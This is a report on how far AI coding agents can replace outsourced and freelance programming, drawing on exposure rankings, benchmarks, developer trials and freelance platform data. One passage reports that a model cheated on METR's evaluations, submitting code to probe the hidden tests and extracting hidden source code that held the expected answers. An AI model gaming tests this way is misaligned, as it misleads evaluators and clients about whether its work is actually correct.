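A ranking of freelance skills shows how misleading a score based on a name can be. In *Automation without Borders*, Betai and Chen (2026) took more than 2,700 skills from a large online freelance marketplace. For each skill, they asked a GPT model 100 times how well generative AI could do the tasks that require that skill with minimal human input, then averaged the answers.

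| Skill | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | 9.43 |
| Programming | 9.29 |
| Coding | 9.25 |
| Word processing | 9.24 |
| Proofreading | 9.05 |
| Copy typing | 9.02 |
| Web development | 9.02 |
| Soldering | 2.87 |
| COBOL | 2.82 |
| Asbestos removal | 2.50 |
| MySpace | 1.44 |

COBOL is a business programming language from 1959 that still runs important systems at many banks. It has the lowest score of any programming language in the ranking, though several other skills score lower. Taken literally, the scores mean that AI is excellent at programming but slightly worse at COBOL than at soldering, which is manual work.

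Betai and Chen describe the bottom of their list as a mixture of physical skills, obsolete technologies and highly specialised fields. COBOL appears there close to Palm, Symbian and Google Wave, three technologies that have largely disappeared. The model may have associated COBOL with dead technology, or COBOL's position may reflect a real difficulty: banks keep most of their COBOL code private, so models have had less of it to learn from. Averaging 100 answers reduces random variation but can't show which explanation is right.

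Such a low score is hard to reconcile with the fact that IBM has, since 2023, sold a tool that uses a language model to translate COBOL into Java, a newer language. The tool's being on sale doesn't prove that its translations are reliable, and converting a few programs is much easier than replacing a bank's whole accounts system. Still, it suggests that language models can do more of a COBOL programmer's work than of asbestos removal, for which no such product is sold.

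Conversion should also be easier for an agent because the old program completely describes what the new one must do, even if it is hard to read, and a team can run both programs on the same data and compare the results. Writing new COBOL for a vague request has neither advantage. A single score for "COBOL" covers both kinds of work, although they would score very differently if clearly specified tasks are the first to be automated.

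The top of the ranking has a similar problem. Software engineering, which includes design, scores slightly higher than coding, but coding should score higher if narrow, specified work leads to high scores. The difference is too small to mean much.

### Size, specification and ease of checking

None of these scores directly measures a task's size, how completely it is specified or how easily someone can check the result, which are the three features the case for early displacement depends on. The tasks being scored are usually defined too broadly. For example, O\*NET treats modifying existing software to fix errors, adapt it to new hardware or improve its performance as a single task for software developers. A one-hour bug fix and six months of work on a slow payment system therefore get the same score.

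Eloundou and colleagues also measured time savings as a percentage, so their scores don't reflect how long a task takes. The step-by-step accounts by Wan and colleagues include minutes, so they could in principle show whether AI saves a larger share of the time on short tasks. But they describe how a typical worker does a task, not the work on a particular ticket.

Gupta and Kumar come closest to scoring specification. They lower a task's score if its description contains words that suggest a person must step in, by 25% for dealings such as negotiating prices, 30% for legal responsibility, and 20% for emergencies and unusual cases. They don't lower the score for keeping customer records in an automated system. The reduction for unusual cases is relevant because specifications often leave them out. But the method misses tasks that need a person and whose descriptions lack such words. Consulting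 clients to resolve problems after a sale is one example. They also left out software occupations.

Other studies assume the instructions are complete. When Wan and colleagues wrote artificial requests to test models, they had another model check that each request contained all the information needed to answer it. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it leaves out the difference between a finished specification and a few sentences from the billing department.

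Tacit knowledge is missing for a similar reason. Eloundou and colleagues (2023) warned that task lists may leave out skills that competent workers need but nobody writes down. The omission could matter for jobs, since the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found rising employment among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge.

The scores reflect ease of checking only indirectly, through the requirement of equal quality. That requirement depends on someone being able to recognise equal quality, but the scores don't measure how much work that takes. A ticket with a full set of automated tests and one that needs two days of manual checking can therefore be in the same class. Anthropic's extra weight for automated use may capture part of the difference, because people are more willing to leave a task to a model if they can check the result quickly. However, they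 may also leave it to a model because mistakes have minor consequences.

The scores also describe American jobs. Companies often hire data workers abroad to help train AI systems, but O\*NET has no separate category for these workers. A tester in Bengaluru who runs the same written steps all day gets the same score as an American tester, who may also decide what to test. To compare outsourced with in-house work, researchers would need to score individual tickets from both and record each ticket's length, instructions and tests.

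## How well models complete real software tasks

Trials on actual software work show differences between tasks that exposure scores mostly miss. In these trials, models do best when the instructions are complete and a program can check the answer, as the case for early displacement predicts. Task size still matters, but less than it did, because the best models now finish many tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. No published trial seems to compare outsourced tickets with in-house ones, so the results show which features make software work easy for a model, but not whether outsourced work has more of them.

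### Tests built from paid work

In early 2025 OpenAI published SWE-Lancer, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models). It contains more than 1,400 real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, worth $1 million in total, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025). The jobs ranged from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features. In some, the model had to write code, which automated tests checked by operating the program as a user would. In others, it had to choose between freelancers' proposals, as the client's manager had done. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 26% of the coding jobs in the public part of the benchmark. Most of these coding jobs were still too hard to automate, even with a written description, a price and a test.

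*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* introduced a benchmark of more than 1,100 freelance-style tasks, with an average estimated price of about $306. A program scores the answers, so researchers can repeat the test cheaply, but the benchmark leaves out jobs whose results only a client can judge. Many coding benchmarks have the same bias, so their scores overstate how well models would do on a random sample of paid work.

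*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead tested AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, and the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The low score fits the idea that whole projects are harder than tickets, but many of these projects also required drawings, video or 3D models, so size was not the only difference.

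Both results are now mainly of historical interest because AI companies have since replaced the models several times. Newer tests use much longer tasks and stricter standards.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

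To estimate a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its success rate from task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

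Like good outsourced tickets, METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can check the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is best understood as one that a new hire or freelance contractor who doesn't already know the project could do in two hours. A developer who joined an offshore team last month is in much the same position, but an in-house programmer with ten years at a bank might do the same task in far less time. This partly supports the argument that high turnover makes a team easier to replace, because the agent has to match a newcomer instead of an expert.

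The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

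Models did worse when the task required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task resembles business software, but the weaker results than in coding are what we would expect from Karpathy's and Wei's arguments about checkable work.

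The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors are plausible for long tasks because timing people on them is expensive. METR (2026) reports that only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January 2026 version of the test had measured human times.

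*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how much harder tasks become for models as they take humans longer. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily beyond that. Splitting a half-hour ticket into five-minute pieces would therefore barely help an agent, while splitting a week's work into half-hour tickets could help a lot, if someone can specify and check the pieces separately.

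### How reliable are agents on longer tasks?

A client that wants to leave an agent unattended needs a success rate well above 50%. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success but only about an hour at 80%. METR's curve relates the success rate p to the time t that a task takes a person:

p / (1 − p) = (H / t)^k

H is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that k is about 0.53. If the curve for the newest models has the same slope, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 2 hours and a 90% horizon of about 25 minutes. The table shows what this would mean for tasks of different lengths, with extrapolated values in the last column.

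| Time a person needs | Success with a 14.5-hour horizon | Success with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 85% |
| 8 hours | 58% | 66% |
| 40 hours | 37% | 45% |

These figures are rough. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, and METR (2026) reported that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. The extrapolated two hours could therefore be nearly four.

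Models' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. A model is only moderately less likely to complete a task that takes a person eight hours than one that takes an hour. Success also varies greatly among tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always failed at another third, so retrying those would not have helped. Something besides length must explain much of the difference, and the quality of the instructions and the standard for accepting the work are obvious candidates.

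### Passing the tests and being accepted

SWE-bench Verified was for a long time the best-known test of coding agents. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. A model gets a description of a problem, edits the code, and succeeds if the result passes automated tests. The problems are close to small maintenance tickets. In one sample, the original human solutions changed about 17 lines on average.

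That sample comes from a study by METR (2026) of whether code that passes the tests is good enough to use. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and 47 human changes that their projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much reviewers can disagree about the same code. After adjusting for this, METR found that about half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not good enough to add to the project.

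Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or did not fix the original problem. A bank might tolerate clumsy code in a report it plans to use once, but not a rebate calculation that breaks the invoices. Automated tests alone can evidently miss far more than one failure in ten, which was enough to make the agent a bad choice in some cases in the earlier cost example.

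The study covers models from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer, including one at an offshore vendor, usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions and feedback could fix many of the problems, and does not regard the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

In February 2026 OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of progress. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores, and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. METR's maintainers found a valid solution among the rejected changes for only 1 of 27 problems, but the sample was small and may not represent the problems OpenAI examined.

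Agents can also pass a test by cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it submitted code to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. A client that relies only on automated acceptance tests would be vulnerable to the same cheating, so someone may still need to read the code.

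### Would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, introduced FrontierCode in June 2026 to measure whether code is good enough to merge, not just whether it passes tests. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that models can already write correct code and that the important question is whether they can write good code.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, released in October. More than 20 experienced open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and wrote the grading criteria. A code change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Any other change is scored on the full list of criteria.

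The table compares several models on the two most recent versions. The score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the other scores come from Cognition.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
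| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

A failed change scores zero and no change can score more than 100%, so Fable's score of 49.1% means that at least about half of its attempts met every blocking criterion. The other attempts would need more work, or a person would have to redo them. The score is not the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge.

The harder version widened the gap between models. Claude Opus 5.5 kept about 83% of its earlier score, but Kimi K3 kept only 40%. The human solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, so larger tasks probably explain part of the drop. But Cognition also made the grading stricter and added new kinds of task, so the effect of size can't be isolated. A vendor that chooses a model by its results on small, easy tickets could still find that it handles larger ones much worse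 than expected.

### When the instructions are incomplete

Cognition reports that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications, but struggle to work out what a user wants and to respect unwritten requirements. Its example of a carefully specified task comes from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The task is difficult, but there is little doubt about what counts as success. The model has to write a replacement for part of NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The instructions list the features to include and leave out, and require the new version to give the same answers as the old one and run at least 5,000 times as fast.

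FrontierCode 2.0 deliberately specifies less in its task descriptions. A task might describe a bug in one part of the code when a related part has the same bug, and a thorough developer would find and fix both. Similarly, the rebate ticket might mention invoices but not the refunds that use the same calculation. Developers also expect a change to reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and include tests that catch real mistakes.

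None of this measures exactly how much performance falls when a specification is incomplete. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same models the same tasks with full and partial instructions. For example, suppose an agent completes a fully specified rebate ticket 90% of the time. If the ticket does not explain what "volume" means or what happens to customers who join mid-month, and the agent guesses each correctly 80% of the time, its success rate falls to 58%. The cost per accepted ticket in the earlier example would rise from $72 to about $113, assuming the bank notices the wrong guesses.

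The agent could ask instead of guessing, but someone at the bank would have to answer. Offshore developers have the same problem, and the German bank's complaints about its Indian vendors closely resemble Cognition's complaint about models. Incomplete instructions therefore make in-house programmers who already know the answers harder to replace with a model than a remote team that would also have to ask.

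### Developers with and without AI

Trials with developers measure how AI affects people's work, whereas benchmarks test a model working alone. The best-known trial is METR's from 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR later suggested that this result is somewhat less surprising given that code that passes tests may still not satisfy maintainers.

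A follow-up with newer tools, which METR published in February 2026, suggested that AI saved time instead. Developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited developers took about 4% less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR had trouble running the trial because developers had become less willing to let chance decide whether they could use AI, a problem that Rosa Del Mar (2026) also notes. If those who expect the largest benefit refuse to take part, the trial will underestimate how much AI helps.

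Both trials tested developers who had maintained their projects for years, but the workers most relevant to offshoring are those who have just joined a vendor's team. A newcomer could gain more from an agent that quickly explains unfamiliar code, but could also miss more of the agent's mistakes. Chen and Stratton's study of firms also showed that faster coding doesn't always lead to more finished work.

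### Work that employees delegate to agents

AI companies have recently published results on tasks that their own employees give to agents. These results are closer to the decision a client would face, although they are neither benchmarks nor controlled trials. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how coding agents affect the work of the company's researchers. The agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

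That is much lower than METR's results would suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with time horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon at Google. Naam's figures imply that the real horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

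The size of the gap depends on Naam's method for converting benchmark scores into time horizons. If the newest models can do two-hour benchmark tasks at 80% success, as the extrapolation above suggests, the gap with OpenAI's 12 minutes is about tenfold. Some of the tasks employees delegated may also have been impossible, an objection Naam considers. Even a tenfold gap is still large. Real work includes unclear requests and unfamiliar internal systems, while METR chooses tasks that someone new to a project can complete from the instructions.

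In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two strongest models in the test also ranked highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. High benchmark scores therefore do not guarantee work that an employer would accept without changes, though a model that falls short could still save an employee time.

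### Results by kind of task

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in the OpenAI data, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. Checking training runs resembles the monitoring and standard fault-finding in L2 support, where staff know roughly what a problem looks like, while the inference tasks are closer to specialised engineering. In the earlier cost example, an agent needed to succeed 28% of the time to undercut the offshore coder, so it would be worthwhile at a 79% success rate but not at 25%.

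Bug fixes have been studied the most, because open-source projects record both the problem and the accepted solution. Agents are good at small fixes, but the METR and Cognition results suggest that finding every instance of a bug is harder than fixing the one in the ticket. New features involve more choices about design and scope, so they probably need more review, though Cognition's overall scores do not show how large the difference is.

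An agent can follow a tester's written script and compare the result with the expected one. Writing useful tests, however, requires knowing how the code might fail, and Cognition lists tests that catch real bugs among the things users want but often do not request. The junior manual testers on an offshore team are therefore probably more exposed to automation than the person who designs their test plan.

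Translating code from one programming language to another should suit agents unusually well, as the COBOL example suggested. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark of 34 large projects, including rebuilding git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, in the language Zig. Models have up to 20 hours for each project. The overall score combines translation projects with very different ones, such as forecasting the weather, so it doesn't show how much easier translation is.

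## What happened to freelance programming jobs

Freelance platforms such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com provide the closest available test of whether language models reduce demand for small coding tasks. A client posts a description of a job, with the skills it requires and a budget. Freelancers around the world bid for it, and the client picks one, usually for a fixed price. The client has no obligation to post another job, so if ChatGPT can do the next one, demand falls immediately. A company with a three-year offshore contract may have to wait until the contract ends.

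Freelance programming jobs, like outsourced tickets, are mostly small and remote, though some posts describe large projects. They are not always well specified, and a post may contain only a few sentences and no tests. The main studies show what happened to small remote jobs in general, but none measures how complete the descriptions are, so they cannot show whether the best-specified jobs disappeared first.

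### Fewer posts for coding

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that weekly posts for writing, software and engineering jobs on a large freelance platform fell by 21% relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They considered the first group prone to automation and the second more manual, and compared the two using difference-in-differences on about 1.2 million fixed-price jobs posted between July 2021 and July 2023. The table gives separate estimates for writing, software and engineering, and shows how much they change with the statistical method.

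| Kind of work | Fall in posts, main method | Fall in posts, three other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 30% | 21–32% |
| Software, app and web development | 21% | 15–17% |
| Engineering | 10% | 8–21% |

Demand for coding fell less than demand for writing under all four methods, and by 15 to 17% under three of them. The engineering jobs are mostly electrical engineering with some coding. The evidence on them is less consistent, since one method shows a larger decline than for software.

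The estimate for software also depends heavily on the comparison group. The paper's averages imply that in a typical country and week, software posts fell by about 30%, data entry posts by 21%, and audio and video posts by 7% each. Software therefore fell by about 11% relative to data entry but 25% relative to audio and video. Data entry is a questionable benchmark because data entry keyers rank third in Anthropic's later measure of observed exposure. If ChatGPT also reduced demand for data entry, the study's estimate understates its effect on software. If a business slowdown hit software harder than video, the estimate would overstate that effect.

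Demirci and colleagues give several reasons to attribute the drop in job posts to ChatGPT. Demand for the two sets of work followed similar trends before the release, and when they repeated the analysis with false release dates, they found no significant effect. Posts also fell most for the kinds of work that people searched for together with "ChatGPT" on Google, although that comparison covers only six kinds of work.

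The size of the decline is still surprising, because the models of 2023 could not do most freelance coding jobs by themselves. Even in early 2025, the best model completed only about a quarter of the Upwork coding jobs in OpenAI's public test. But a model can replace a freelancer without doing the whole job if the client can do the rest. Someone who used to pay a freelancer $50 to repair a web form might now do it with ChatGPT's help, and the smallest jobs are probably the easiest to replace this way.

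If clients stopped posting simple jobs and kept posting complex ones, the remaining jobs should be larger and harder. Among clients who posted both before and after the release, the maximum budget for automation-prone jobs rose by 5.7% relative to the comparison group. In the journal version, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) describe the remaining jobs as more complex and better paid. But in the 2024 version, complexity, measured by the number of skills in each post, rose by only 0.5%, which is weak evidence of such a shift.

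ChatGPT also created some work. The researchers found 903 posts that asked for ChatGPT skills, 82% of them in software and web development, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Those roughly 740 jobs made up for very little of the decline, because clients posted hundreds of thousands of software jobs on the platform over the two years.

### More bidders for each programming job

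Programmers can also lose work to other people who use ChatGPT. In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined 1.6 million jobs posted on a large platform between September 2021 and August 2023, and the bids for them. They sorted the jobs into 1,083 small markets by skill and treated the markets closest to what language models can do as exposed. Posts in the exposed markets fell by about a fifth relative to the others, close to what Demirci and colleagues found. Bids fell by less, so each remaining job attracted more bids on average.

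Competition increased most in programming, where bids per job rose by about 22%, compared with 9% in other exposed markets. Demand fell by about as much in programming as in those markets. If clients still award the same share of jobs, 22% more bids per job reduces a bidder's average chance of winning by 18%.

Liu and colleagues concluded that the extra bidders were existing freelancers who had moved into programming because ChatGPT helped them write code. They found no significant difference in new registrations between programming and other work. The freelancers who moved tended to have good records. Among freelancers who had earned money before ChatGPT's release, those in exposed work raised the programming content of the jobs they bid for by about 11 percentage points relative to those in less exposed work. It fell slightly among freelancers who had earned nothing.

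Here a person still does the job, but trained programmers have to compete with people who used to write or translate for a living. Programming jobs on the platform paid about 40% more than others, so people had a good reason to switch. If the same thing happened in outsourcing, vendors could recruit from a wider pool, and programmers' pay could fall before the number of jobs did. The data end in August 2023, however, and the opportunity may not last, because today's coding agents can do many of the simpler programming jobs these freelancers moved into.

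### Do clients still care who does the work?

Hui, Reshef and Zhou tracked freelancers on Upwork instead of job posts. According to their summary in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, freelancers in exposed occupations had 2% fewer new contracts a month and earned 5% less after ChatGPT's release. These figures are for copyediting, proofreading and other text-heavy work, so they are poor evidence about programming. They are also much smaller than the declines in posts, perhaps partly because many posts never lead to a contract, and losing those posts doesn't reduce anyone's income. On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, clients awarded as few as a quarter of the jobs they posted.

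Freelancers with the best records lost more work than others in the same occupation. Hui and colleagues suggest that less experienced freelancers can now use AI to produce work of similar quality, so clients have less reason to pay extra for top-rated ones.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tested this idea on 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each of 49,610 freelancers would win in a quarter. The model used four kinds of information: freelancers' descriptions of themselves, their education and experience, their record on the platform, and their hourly rate. They then calculated how much each kind contributed to the prediction, and whether its contribution changed more in job categories with higher exposure scores.

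After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of freelancers' backgrounds to predicted demand fell by 7.8% in the most exposed category relative to an unexposed one, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. The fall is partly arithmetic, because the four contributions add up to predicted demand. That total fell by about 7%, so at least some of them had to shrink.

A more direct test compares freelancers with each other. Before the release, those with strong backgrounds won more contracts than those with weak ones. Afterwards, this lead shrank by 6% more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one, and by 10% more in the last year of the data. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers, by about 8% in that last year, but the estimate for the whole period was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

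Translation, not programming, is the most exposed category. For a freelancer with the median exposure score, the same estimates imply that contracts fell by only about 2% relative to unexposed work. Siddiq and Zhang had profiles and hourly rates only from March 2026, so they had to assume that most of this information had changed little since 2021. Their data also omitted people who had closed their accounts by March 2026. If those people had lost the most work, the true decline was larger.

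Siddiq and Zhang found that AI may make workers more interchangeable. Interchangeability could also lead to automation, as in the argument that offshore teams are easy to automate because their members are interchangeable. Siddiq and Zhang did not test whether clients replace interchangeable workers sooner, but the two effects could reinforce each other, because a client who chooses mainly on price has little reason to prefer a person to a cheaper agent.

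*The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (Stephany, 2026) also argues that freelancers with commodified skills face more pressure than those with complex expertise. This is compatible with the larger losses among top-rated freelancers, because a proofreader with an excellent record still sells a service that many others offer.

### Did companies buy AI instead?

If companies are replacing freelancers with AI, those that cut freelance spending the most should spend more on AI. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, looked for this pattern among customers of Ramp, the expense management company where Stevens works. The study covers firms that bought freelance work in both the first and second quarters of 2022. The share of total spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to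 OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 paid them nothing three years later.

Stevens then grouped firms by the share of their spending that went to marketplaces before ChatGPT, and treated the heaviest users as the most exposed to AI. These firms spent only $0.03 more on AI for each $1 they cut from marketplace spending, compared with $0.30 in the next heaviest group.

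The paper's other figures imply about $0.05 of AI spending for each $1 cut from marketplaces, rather than $0.03. Relative to the least exposed firms, the most exposed ones raised AI's share of spending by 0.8 percentage points and cut marketplaces' share by 15 points. The paper also describes the most exposed firms both as the top quarter and as firms that spent at least 75% of their money on marketplaces, which could be very different groups.

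Both ratios overstate the saving because they leave out the time a firm's own staff spend instructing the AI and checking its work. In the earlier ticket example, an agent with a 50% success rate uses $10 of computing per accepted ticket, while the offshore coder receives $167. That is $0.06 of AI for each $1 of labour, close to Stevens's figures, but including the cost of checking reduces the saving from 94% to 44%. Stevens also counted only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic, not those to Google, Microsoft or the engineers who set up AI systems.

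It is also uncertain whether AI caused the cuts. Stevens selected firms that were buying freelance work in early 2022, and many may simply have finished a project. A firm that spent an unusually large share on freelancers in one quarter will probably spend less later, with or without AI. Indeed, the most exposed firms had spent significantly more on marketplaces in the last quarter of 2021, so their spending was already falling before ChatGPT existed. Stevens notes the problem but points out that the later drop was much larger and lasted longer.

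Stevens also gets the timing wrong, dating ChatGPT's release to October 2022 instead of 30 November. The statistical model counts the effect of AI from the third quarter of 2022, which ended two months before the release, so some of the supposed effect came before its cause. This matters more for the early results than for those from 2025.

Finally, the study combines every kind of freelance work, including marketing and management consulting, so its results don't isolate what happened to programming. Most of the AI spending also did not replace freelancers, since AI's share of total spending rose by 2.85 percentage points, more than five times the 0.52-point fall in freelance marketplaces' share. Many firms were evidently buying AI for other purposes, and some of them might have cut freelance work anyway.

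### Platforms since coding agents arrived

The studies that measure programming separately end in 2023, before coding agents could do much. Later evidence covers freelance work of all kinds, but most of it suggests the decline has continued. Siddiq and Zhang found that demand in the most exposed category was 9.6% lower in the year to March 2026, compared with 7.0% over the whole period since ChatGPT's release.

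Fiverr, which is known for small jobs at set prices, had 21.9% fewer active buyers in its latest results as of October 2026 than a year earlier, and its marketplace revenue had fallen by 15.5%, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026). Fiverr's managers attribute part of the decline to weaker demand for the work most exposed to automation. Malo and colleagues warn that Fiverr and Upwork sell many services besides software, and that both companies' share prices began falling well before coding agents appeared.

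Upwork, which has declined more slowly, argues that AI is making skilled freelancers more valuable. Its *Future Workforce Index 2026* (Upwork, 2026) reports that earnings rose by 45% in a year for freelancers doing more complex work with AI. In generative AI and creative production, which it treats as simpler work, freelancers started 90% more contracts but earned 13% less on each. Upwork has an interest in this argument because it takes a share of what clients pay. It also gives growth rates but not amounts, so the fastest-growing categories may still be small.

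This growth has not made up for Upwork's losses elsewhere. The company had 855,000 active clients in September 2024 and 794,000 a year later (Upwork, 2025). By mid-2026 it had 763,000, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*, and the quarterly value of work on the platform had fallen 3.6% in a year to $966 million. It fell to $914 million the next quarter, when chief executive Hayden Brown described a "rotation toward higher-value, more complex work" (Upwork, 2026).

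Upwork had earlier classed about 10% of the work on its platform, by value, as more exposed to automation. PYMNTS reports that this part was shrinking faster than the company expected, and that the simplest assignments were affected most. If the other 90% had stayed constant, a total decline of 3.6% would mean the exposed part had shrunk by about 36% in a year. This is the clearest sign that simple jobs are disappearing first, though Upwork has not shown how much of that work was coding.

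Spending per client rose 5% to a record $5,230 over the same year. Clients could be ordering larger projects, as Upwork says, but the average would also rise if the clients who spend the least left and the rest spent no more than before.

### From single jobs to long offshore contracts

Low wages did not protect freelancers. About 92% of the freelancers in the study by Liu and colleagues came from developing economies, yet demand for exposed work still fell. This result probably carries over best to offshoring, because it weakens the argument that clients have little reason to automate work that is already cheap.

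The speed of the freelance decline is a less reliable guide to offshoring, because contracts can delay cuts. Suppose AI led every client to cut its orders by 20% as soon as it could. Freelance orders would fall by 20% almost at once. If offshore contracts lasted three years and ended at evenly spaced dates, only 22% of them would come up for renewal in the first eight months, so total offshore orders would fall by about 4%. A small early decline in offshoring would therefore not show that the work was safe from automation. Clients with hourly contracts might be able to cut sooner.

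Offshore clients also buy more than single tasks. The average Upwork client's $5,230 would pay for about 35 of the $150 tickets in the earlier example. A small business might replace that work with an AI subscription and some of an employee's time, but a bank could not replace its vendor's whole service so easily. Hui and colleagues warn that freelance results may not apply to long-term contracts. Siddiq and Zhang think freelance work may be especially prone to commoditisation because it comes in separate contracts with clear deliverables.

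The effect on price could still spread to outsourcing. A client often has little say over which of a vendor's programmers do the work, so it pays for the vendor's reputation rather than theirs. If AI makes vendors' work more alike, as it seems to have done for freelancers, an established vendor will find it harder to charge more than its rivals when a contract comes up for renewal.

In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, which Malo and colleagues cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against one or more software purchases because coding agents let it build what it needed. The survey covered software products, not outsourced services, and did not measure how much the organisations would have spent.

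## What happened to employed programmers in rich countries

A company that needs less freelance code can stop posting jobs immediately, but it usually keeps its employed programmers and at first only hires fewer new ones. If language models reduce the demand for employed programmers, people looking for a first job should therefore be affected before those who already have one. Most of the detailed evidence comes from the United States.

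### Programmers and developers in official statistics

American statistics count computer programmers, who mainly code to someone else's design, separately from software developers. If this kind of coding is automated first, programmers should do worse than developers. The main figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* and *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*.

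| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 121,200 (2024) | 1,717,800 (2025) |
| Median annual pay, May 2025 | $100,390 | $135,980 |
| Projected change in jobs, 2024–34 | −6% | +16% |
| Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 | – | +10% |

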